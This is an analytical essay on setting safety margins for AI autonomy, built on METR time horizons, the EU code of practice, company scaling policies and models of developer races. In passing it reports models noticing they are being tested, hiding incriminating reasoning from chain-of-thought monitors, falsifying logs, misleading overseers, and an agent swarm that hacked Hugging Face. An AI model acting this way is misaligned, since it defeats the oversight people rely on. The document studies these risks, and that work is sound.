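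Looking inside a model may help more than reading what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the results even roughly.

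OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks comes closest to a test under real working conditions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a staged scenario provides, but a replay only covers past situations, so it can't show what a model would do with powers it hasn't yet been given.

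### Failures that stay hidden

Engineers give cast iron a larger safety factor than ordinary steel. Steel stretches before it breaks, which gives people time to notice, but cast iron can crack without warning.

The MIRI essay makes a related distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. The essay raises the concern that AI training turns evident failures into hidden ones. If developers train a model until it stops failing a test for deception, they may have made it honest or taught it to deceive without getting caught, and the test result would look the same.

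OpenAI's findings on Astra give some support to this worry. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not trained directly on the content of this reasoning, so the change probably did not come from directly penalising the model for honest reasoning. It warned that if the trend continued in later models, it would soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

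So far, most AI failures have been obvious enough for people to stop them. If monitoring keeps getting weaker, AI will become more like cast iron, which breaks with little warning. Engineers use wider safety margins for brittle materials, and by the same rule AI would need a wider margin even if nothing had gone wrong.

### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers who use a safety factor assume that accidents happen when the load on a part exceeds its strength. Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, has argued for decades that this is the wrong model for complex systems. In Leveson's view, safety depends on keeping a system within constraints, and accidents happen when the people, rules and machines that should enforce those constraints fail to do so, even if every part works as its designers intended.

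Steve Barrett and colleagues applied this view to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Their method begins with the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Analysts then map who controls what, look for actions that would be unsafe, and trace possible causes in the controller, its means of acting, its sensors or the process it controls. One example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

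An online essay named after Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that a controller must be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. A company whose agent can falsify its own logs can no longer reliably sense what the agent is doing. A regulator with too few experts may receive every report but be unable to understand them.

The essay also notes that, unlike almost everything else engineers build, an AI system can "act back" on the people and institutions meant to control it, for example by misleading them or by replacing the researchers who might have raised an alarm.

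A safety factor divides capacity by load, so it can overstate the margin when a growing load also reduces capacity. Suppose people's ability to control AI is 200 on some invented scale and the demands that AI places on it are 100, for a safety factor of 2. If the demands rise by half and the ability stays the same, the factor falls to 1.33. But if the same change also reduces people's ability to control AI by a quarter, both numbers are 150 and the factor is 1, which leaves no margin.

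Leveson's approach explains loss of control better than the comparison with steel does, but it doesn't specify where to set the limit. Barrett and colleagues leave out misaligned goals and don't try to settle whether companies should train more capable systems. They call it an open question whether the method would work for systems far more advanced than today's, and have so far worked out only a simple arrangement, without multiple agents or self-improving systems.

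Control engineering does supply one usable number, the margin needed to cover a delayed response. If a regulator needs six months to respond to a test result, time horizons will grow about 3.2-fold in the meantime at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The trigger therefore has to be at least a factor of about 3.2 below the limit, just as a driver has to leave room for reaction time as well as braking.

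### What engineers can still lend

Pilots traditionally approach a runway at about 1.3 times the stall speed, the speed below which the wings no longer hold the aircraft up. At that speed, the wings can produce about 1.69 times the lift needed for straight and level flight, because lift grows with the square of speed. But a level turn banked at 60 degrees requires twice the lift of straight flight, so the aircraft would stall even at that approach speed. Pilots therefore follow an operating envelope, a set of limits on factors such as speed, weight and turning that apply together.

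An envelope, in which one limit depends on another, suits AI better than a single limit on autonomy. An agent might work unsupervised for eight hours if it can only read files, for half an hour if it can change them, and not at all if it can move money. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has published a white paper on guardrails, the restrictions that could keep a model within such limits. Test pilots find an aircraft's stall speed by stalling it at a safe height, and an operator could find where an agent starts to exceed its instructions by giving it fake money and copied files. This works for mistakes that people can recover from, provided the agent treats the fake money as real.

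Toxicologists use a separate safety factor for each source of uncertainty. An AI regulator might want separate factors for errors in the test, better prompting and tools than the evaluators used, growth in capability before the next test, and differences between the test and real use. Suppose each factor is 3, chosen to cover 95 per cent of cases. Multiplying them gives 81, which is right if all four errors rise and fall together. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 3^√4, or 9. With a threshold at 400 hours, the limit would be about five hours in the first case and 44 in the second. Listing the factors separately lets critics challenge each one and makes it harder for several officials to allow for the same error without noticing.

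Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also treats AI safety as a kind of safety engineering. The principles he borrows include backup systems, giving each system only the access it needs, designing systems to fail safely, and using several layers of defence. He also stresses rare events that do enormous harm. None of these principles requires measuring autonomy or knowing the danger threshold, so most of the objections to safety factors don't apply to them.

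Layers of defence help most when they fail independently. If three safeguards each independently miss 1 per cent of dangerous actions, only one in a million will get past all three. But if one dangerous action in a thousand can defeat them all, the combined rate is about one in a thousand, which is about a thousand times higher. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest checking AI guardrails for it. Three monitors built on similar models that read the same chain of thought could easily share a weakness. A filter, a disconnected network and a person who must approve payments are less likely to share one.

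The York engineers also suggest a way to collect failure statistics without waiting for disasters. A developer that relies on several safeguards can count an incident each time one of them is triggered, and set a target for the number of incidents. These records would show how often the outer safeguards fail, information that refineries have and AI companies mostly lack.

Engineering's reasoning about margins therefore applies to AI much better than its numbers do. Nobody can justify a factor of 1.5 or 100 for autonomy. Regulators can estimate factors for test error and for growth during a delay, because people have measured both. They can't yet estimate one for how a model responds to being tested, because that changed too much between two releases, or for where the danger threshold lies. They should defend any factor they choose for the threshold as a decision about how much risk to accept.

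## How large a margin do present rules require, and is it enough?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires a safety margin for the most advanced models but doesn't specify its size. Signing the code is one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The drafters expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

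Under Measure 4.1, a developer has to define tiers of risk based on what its models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then applies the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment
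- errors of assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do
- failing safeguards, which somebody might get round, switch off or subvert

This is a sensible list, but it doesn't clearly cover the possibility that the developer has set a tier at the wrong level. The failure to cover that kind of error was the main weakness of the buffer for fish stocks. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so one developer could set a margin of 10 per cent and another a factor of 10, and both could claim to comply.

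Loss of control is one of four risks that the code names specifically. Developers who find capability tiers unsuitable may use different criteria for other risks, but they must use tiers for these four. They therefore have to choose measurable levels of ability for loss of control, even though Stix and colleagues concluded that present methods cannot establish the level of that danger. Any tier they choose will partly be a guess, so its safety margin matters a lot.

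One of the code's recitals (the statements of principle that come before the rules) recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where the data are too poor for a complete assessment. In practice, this means developers should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. That is close to the weak form of the principle, so it doesn't help anyone decide how large a margin should be.

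Measure 7.2 may prove more useful. A developer releasing a model must give the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions, so it can compare companies' margins and ask the company with the smallest margin to explain it. The public can't easily make this comparison, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

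The drafters recommended regular updates to the chapter, for example every two years. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between updates.

### From numbers to words in company policies

Some companies' early safety policies were more specific about margins than their later ones. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required it to test a model every time the model's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Anthropic aimed to design warning tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could have four times as much effective computing power by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 to cover all errors combined. That margin was thin, but outsiders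 could check how it was calculated.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and an "adequate" buffer, but did not state the buffer's size. In February 2025 the company replaced the sixfold interval with alert thresholds, which are test results meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Anthropic's later policy likewise relied on a judgement that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds.

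Dropping the numbers was defensible, since nobody knew how much computing power separated a warning sign from a dangerous ability. But a company under commercial pressure can shrink a margin described as "sufficiently far" without having to announce a change.

The table gives the companies' triggers for AI research in their 2025 policies.

| Company | Lower trigger | Higher trigger |
|---|---|---|
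| Anthropic | Could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | Could dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| OpenAI | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI progress over historical rates | Could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

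These triggers describe the worrying ability itself rather than a test result below it, so any margin has to come from how the company tests for that ability. One version of OpenAI's higher trigger has a negative margin, because it is met only after the company has sustained a faster pace of progress for several months. After four months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would already have made 20 months' worth of progress. OpenAI also listed an earlier warning sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

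Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold in its 2026 policy. The policy also counts an acceleration that the company expects but hasn't yet observed. That gives the threshold some margin, but how much depends on how far ahead the company looks.

These policies now place less weight on autonomy on its own. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set risk levels for it, and Google DeepMind's first framework had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented computers. In 2025, OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to a list of topics for further research. Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level with levels for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

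Anthropic kept a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was the closest any of the three came to setting a trigger on the time-horizon scale, but reaching it called for more testing rather than stricter safeguards. The best public models are now well beyond this checkpoint.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by copying each other.

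The scores measure what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly. The criteria came from an earlier proposal led by one of the researchers, and other experts might have chosen different ones. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Plans for reducing the risk of loss of control mostly described open research questions. Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which left them free to decide even whether to pause. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but a commitment to act "as appropriate"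 is hard to violate.

### Limits on ability and limits on risk

Most of these triggers are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold is instead the amount of risk people will accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

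The earlier curve for the danger threshold shows how the two kinds of threshold connect. A regulator who accepts a 5 per cent chance that the limit is above the danger threshold would set the limit at 23 hours. If new research showed that the danger threshold was probably higher, the regulator could raise the limit and keep that chance at 5 per cent. But if a company had published only the 23-hour limit and later raised it to 60 hours, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had responded to evidence or accepted more risk.

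Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for stating the acceptable risk explicitly. They would also have companies set a required strength of safeguards for each level of ability, and pause if they couldn't meet it. This would address one weakness of limiting capability alone, which is that the danger threshold moves when safeguards change.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems on which experts disagree from problems where organisations fail to follow practices that experts agree on. Experts have no consensus on how large an AI safety margin should be, so it would be unfair to blame a company for choosing a different number from its rivals, though failing to state any number is harder to excuse.

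### A margin budget

A rough budget can show how large a margin the code's list might require. This one covers only the distance between the trigger and the limit, like the three tonnes that the town council allowed for errors in its scale. The distance from the limit to the danger threshold is a separate decision. Each allowance is expressed in doublings of time horizon, so the allowances are added rather than multiplied.

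The code requires a developer to update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. Six months at 3.6 months per doubling is 1.7 doublings. The other two allowances, one doubling each, are assumptions.

| Allowance | Doublings | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Growth between six-monthly reviews | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Elicitation gap | 1 | 2 |
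| Measurement error | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3.7 | 12.7 |

The trigger therefore has to be nearly 13 times lower than the limit. If the limit were 400 hours, which is the earlier curve's best estimate of the danger threshold, the trigger would be 31.5 hours. At the current pace, the best public models would reach that trigger in less than a month, even though a 400-hour limit includes no margin for uncertainty about the threshold. If the limit were 23 hours, the trigger would be about 1 hour 50 minutes.

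A model with a 27-hour horizon is above the trigger for any limit below about 340 hours. The same curve, which includes a 10 per cent chance that no danger threshold exists, gives a 42 per cent chance that the threshold is below 340 hours. Anyone who thinks today's models leave an adequate margin must therefore expect a higher threshold than the curve implies, or argue for smaller allowances.

The best argument for a smaller allowance is that a released model doesn't double its horizon every 3.6 months. Better tools and prompts may improve it somewhat, but most of the growth comes from new models, and the code requires a full assessment of each one before it goes on the market. The full 1.7 doublings are appropriate for a limit on everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally, because the code requires only lighter testing before release, at points the company chooses.

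The budget also leaves out safeguard failures, because safeguards affect where the danger threshold lies rather than how capable the model is. If losing one safeguard halved the threshold, covering that possibility would require another factor of two, raising the total to about 25.

### How steady is the growth?

Time horizons doubled about every seven months until early 2025. They then rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

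The trend has otherwise held up well. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A change of that size would move the budget's total factor only to between about 11 and 14.

A change in the pace itself would matter much more. A regulator who relied on the seven-month doubling time in early 2025 would have allowed a factor of 1.8 for six months' growth, but the latest pace requires 3.2. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and according to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, there would be 3.3 doublings in six months and the total factor would rise to 40.

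More frequent reviews are an easy way to reduce the margin. At the present pace, reviews every three months would cut the total factor from nearly 13 to about 7, and monthly reviews to about 5. Reviewing more often than monthly would be difficult, because a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### What tests miss

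METR's procedure shows how an elicitation gap can arise. The evaluators connect the model to software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. They try different versions of this software on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Then they run the model six times on each of the main tasks, with limits on time and text output. Someone who later builds better tools, allows more text or trains the model further may get better performance from it than the evaluators did.

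Teams of agents could widen the elicitation gap. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a month's work is much easier to divide than an hour's. If this holds generally, Cotra suggests, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. But if it did work for a dangerous project, a limit of 400 hours would protect no better than one of 80 hours. Allowing one doubling for the elicitation gap would then be far too little.

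One doubling is probably also too small a margin to cover measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Most human times for long tasks are estimates. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

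The statistical uncertainty can be even larger. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate, or 2.5 doublings. Including 2.5 doublings in the budget instead of one would raise the total factor to 35.

Some of the errors have a known direction. METR bases most task times on people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, which makes hard tasks look easier than they are. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. But METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals who already know the project would need, which would make horizons look too high.

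An error in the human times shifts all the models' horizons together, so a regulator could avoid much of the problem by defining the limit relative to a known model, for example as eight times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why some errors cancel and growth doesn't

The budget adds its allowances together. This is right for the growth allowance, which has to be counted in full because abilities will rise by about 1.7 doublings in six months regardless of any errors in the test.

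Independent random errors partly cancel, as they did when a regulator combined separate safety factors. If the elicitation gap and measurement error were both independent and random, and each needed a margin of one doubling to cover 95 per cent of cases, covering both would take √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, doublings instead of two. The total margin would then fall from 3.7 to 3.1 doublings, reducing the safety factor from nearly 13 to about 8.5.

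But the elicitation gap isn't purely random, since tests usually show less than a model can do. Its average size has to go in whole, as growth does, and only the variation around the average can cancel against other errors. If the average gap is 0.6 doublings and the variation needs another 0.4, the total is

1.67 + 0.6 + √(0.4² + 1²) ≈ 3.34 doublings

which is a factor of about 10. A company that treats every error as random will therefore make its margin too small, and one that simply adds everything will make it somewhat too large. With stakes this high, adding everything is the better mistake.

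### Is a doubling always the same size?

Counting in doublings assumes that each doubling is a similar step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the relationship was close to regular, so the assumption is reasonable for a margin measured in hours. Some of the stricter limits in earlier sections would require a trigger of a few minutes, which would be much less reliable.

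Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the whole scale is misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared horizons inferred from general benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, more than the entire budget.

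If escaping human control takes the kind of messy work that Naam describes, current models may be much further from the danger threshold than their benchmark results suggest. This is one of the better arguments for a smaller margin. The argument is weaker for hacking, where an agent often gets a clear signal of success. A rule has to name the tasks it uses, because otherwise a regulator thinking of benchmarks and a company thinking of its office work could agree on "100 hours" and mean very different limits.

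### When a model passes every test

A test can show that a model's ability is below a given level only if the model fails part of the test, so tests are becoming less useful for this as models improve. Suppose the five hardest tasks in a collection each take a person 30 hours, and a model's chance of success follows METR's curve with β at 1. If the model fails all five, its horizon is probably below about 25 hours, because a model with a longer horizon would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing them all. If it solves all five, its horizon is probably above about 37 hours, but the test sets no upper limit, and the horizon could be 40 hours or 4,000.

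METR ran into this problem in 2026. Most of the tasks in its original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR later expanded the collection, but its *February 2026 progress report* described even the expanded version as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could solve almost all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

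In November, Kinniment and colleagues used new and harder tasks, which let METR report horizons of up to 27 hours. They also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. This is another problem for a scale based on human completion time, which can't be measured for tasks that people can't finish.

New tasks are also expensive. Timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take 100 hours would require 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators could finish sooner by hiring more people, but if the present pace continued, models' horizons would double every 3.6 months in the meantime.

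Models still fail at some work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such failures can still provide an upper bound, but only for the abilities the tasks measure. A model that scores philosophical arguments poorly could still be good enough at hacking to escape.

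Forecasts can partly replace tests. The EU code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. But forecasts can change quickly. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 rose from 24 hours in January to over 100 hours by early March. METR's November figure of 27 hours was closer to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. A forecast that moves by a factor of four in under two months needs its own allowance of about two doublings.

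Evaluators can also look inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic. Much of what METR found had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine the findings. This kind of evidence helps in judging the overall risk, but it doesn't provide a number from which to measure a margin.

Suppose the town council's roadside scale could read no higher than 16 tonnes. A truck that went off the scale might weigh 17 tonnes or 70, so the inspectors couldn't tell how far it was from the 20-tonne limit. They could stop all such trucks or let them all through, but either way they would no longer be applying that limit.

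A regulator can enforce a limit only if tests give reliable readings up to the trigger. METR's older tasks gave reliable readings only up to 16 hours, so under the budget above, the highest enforceable limit was about 200 hours. Once a model exceeds the range that tests can measure reliably, neither side can use them to prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof will lose.

The developer could still ask for approval to run the model with restricted access. An operator can list an agent's passwords, payment limits and network connections without knowing how capable it is. The safety margin would then depend on how well those restrictions hold against a model whose full ability nobody has measured.

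## Can a margin hold when developers compete?

The town council could protect its bridge alone because it controlled the road, but no single body controls AI. Several companies in the United States and China decide separately how far to develop it, and a safety margin works only if all of them keep one.

Economists have studied a similar problem in the laboratory by asking groups to stay clear of a shared danger point, at some cost to each member. The groups usually succeeded when they knew where the danger point was and almost always failed when they had only a vague idea.

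### Ten students and 200 poker chips

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran the best-known of these experiments, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student had €20 in reserve and 20 poker chips, ten worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1. They could keep the chips or put them into a common pool. Each chip in the pool, of either kind, paid every member 5 cents. If the pool had too few chips at the end, every member lost €15.

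Some groups knew that 150 chips would be enough, while others knew only that the number needed was equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. In two more versions, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. Before choosing, students could propose a group target and pledge an individual amount, but neither was binding.

The table shows the temptation a student faces when the students are doing what is best for the group, which is to contribute 15 chips each when the threshold is known and all 20 when it isn't.

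| Threshold | Saved by keeping one €1 chip | Student's own average loss | Whole group's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €1 | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €1 | €0.20 | €2 |

When the threshold is known, one missing chip causes the disaster, so no student gains by keeping it. When the threshold is uncertain, a missing chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so a student who keeps one gains 80 cents on average, but the group as a whole is worse off.

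Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold was uncertain, groups gave so little that disaster was certain or nearly so. They still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. This suggests that developers may also fall short of voluntary promises about AI.

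Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in steps in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one missing chip adds 1/*w* to the chance of disaster. With the payoffs above, keeping the chip stops being worthwhile when

15/*w* + 0.05 > 1

which requires a range narrower than about 16 chips. The students behaved much as this predicts. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, groups often avoided disaster, but with clearly wider ranges they almost always failed.

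An AI developer deciding whether to double time horizon again is in the same position as the students with the wide range. If everyone knew that control failed at 400 hours, a developer at 390 would have nothing to gain by going further. But the threshold is uncertain, and on the earlier curve, going from 27 to 54 hours adds about six percentage points to the chance of crossing it. The developer collects the revenue from that step, while the rest of the world bears most of the risk.

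### How far the game carries over

In one respect, a margin is harder to hold in AI development than in the game. The students' chips counted toward a combined total, so a generous player could make up for a mean one. Loss of control may depend on the single most advanced system, in which case four careful developers can't make up for one careless developer.

In other respects the developers' situation is easier than the students'. There are only a few leading developers, and they hire each other's staff. They also make these choices repeatedly, so they can respond to what the others did last time, whereas the students chose only once.

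The size of the loss matters as much as the uncertainty. If each student had stood to lose €150, paying in would have been worthwhile under the same formula, even with the range from 100 to 200. A chief executive who expects loss of control to be fatal therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, however uncertain the threshold is. The people most tempted to continue are those who think the threshold is far away or the damage can be contained.

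That is a problem because developers disagree about the threshold, whereas the students all had the same odds. Suppose five developers estimate it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one doubling, and each keeps a margin that leaves a 5 per cent chance of overshooting. The chance that at least one of them overshoots is about 23 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each would have to widen its margin from 1.6 doublings to 2.3. Developers who rely on the same evidence will make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the risk to everybody still tends to depend on the most optimistic developer.

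### What a narrow lead does to safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system avoids disaster with probability *s*.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win safely, it gets only 1 − *e* of the value of a safe win of its own. Here *e* stands for enmity, which is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

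*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

so the most safety the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the winning system has a 20 per cent chance of being safe. Halving the lead halves that chance.

In the full model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, giving teams more information can too. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, partly because a close race can push them to take risks only if they know it is close.

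In this deliberately simple model, one team wins everything, safety work always slows a team down, and no team can sign an agreement or inspect a rival. Real companies share a market, and some safety work improves their products. The model is useful for understanding the direction of the pressure on a leading developer, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

### From pausing alone to pacing together

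Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace.

A rough calculation supports the worry. The budget in the previous section put the trigger 3.7 doublings below the limit. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a developer that stopped at the trigger while its rivals continued to the limit would end up about 13 months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A leading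 company that kept the full margin alone would therefore lose several times its usual lead over American rivals, and more than its usual lead over Chinese ones.

But as the payoff table with a rival showed, restraint still matters when a developer falls behind if there is a fair chance that the rival will stop too. The February decision also removed something that competitors might have copied.

By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei did not want training to halt, and expected that an extra year or two before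 models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay, Amodei also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a bounded loss of control. At METR's latest pace, six to 12 months is 1.7 to 3.3 doublings, which is less than the 3.7 needed just to cover growth and errors in testing. If his rough timing is right, developers have already used up part of that allowance.

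Anthropic then took two small steps without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety work by then. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wants other companies to delay as well.

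At METR's latest pace, rivals' time horizons would grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks, which is about 0.4 of a doubling time. The 14-day wait probably has a smaller effect. If each model takes 90 days to build and needs the previous model's help from the first day, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 13 per cent and a 90-day wait would halve it. In practice, both effects would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The gap between 14 days and 90 is a fair indication of how much longer a company will agree to wait when its competitors have to wait too.

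Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains how one company's caution can spread. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade because Anthropic draws others into the race towards superintelligence in exchange for safety practices that are still far from adequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the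 Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning.

The theory that rivals will copy a developer's safety practices is plausible for practices that are visible and require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It is much weaker for a wide margin, because copying it would require rivals to give up their own competitive position.

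### A limit on one number leaks

Pachocki's common limits go further than a delay because they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to reach a milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, before passing a limit. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, not far above the range of 0.68 to 0.7 where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

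In a December reply, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but showed how badly this one can rank models. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the index.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
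|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

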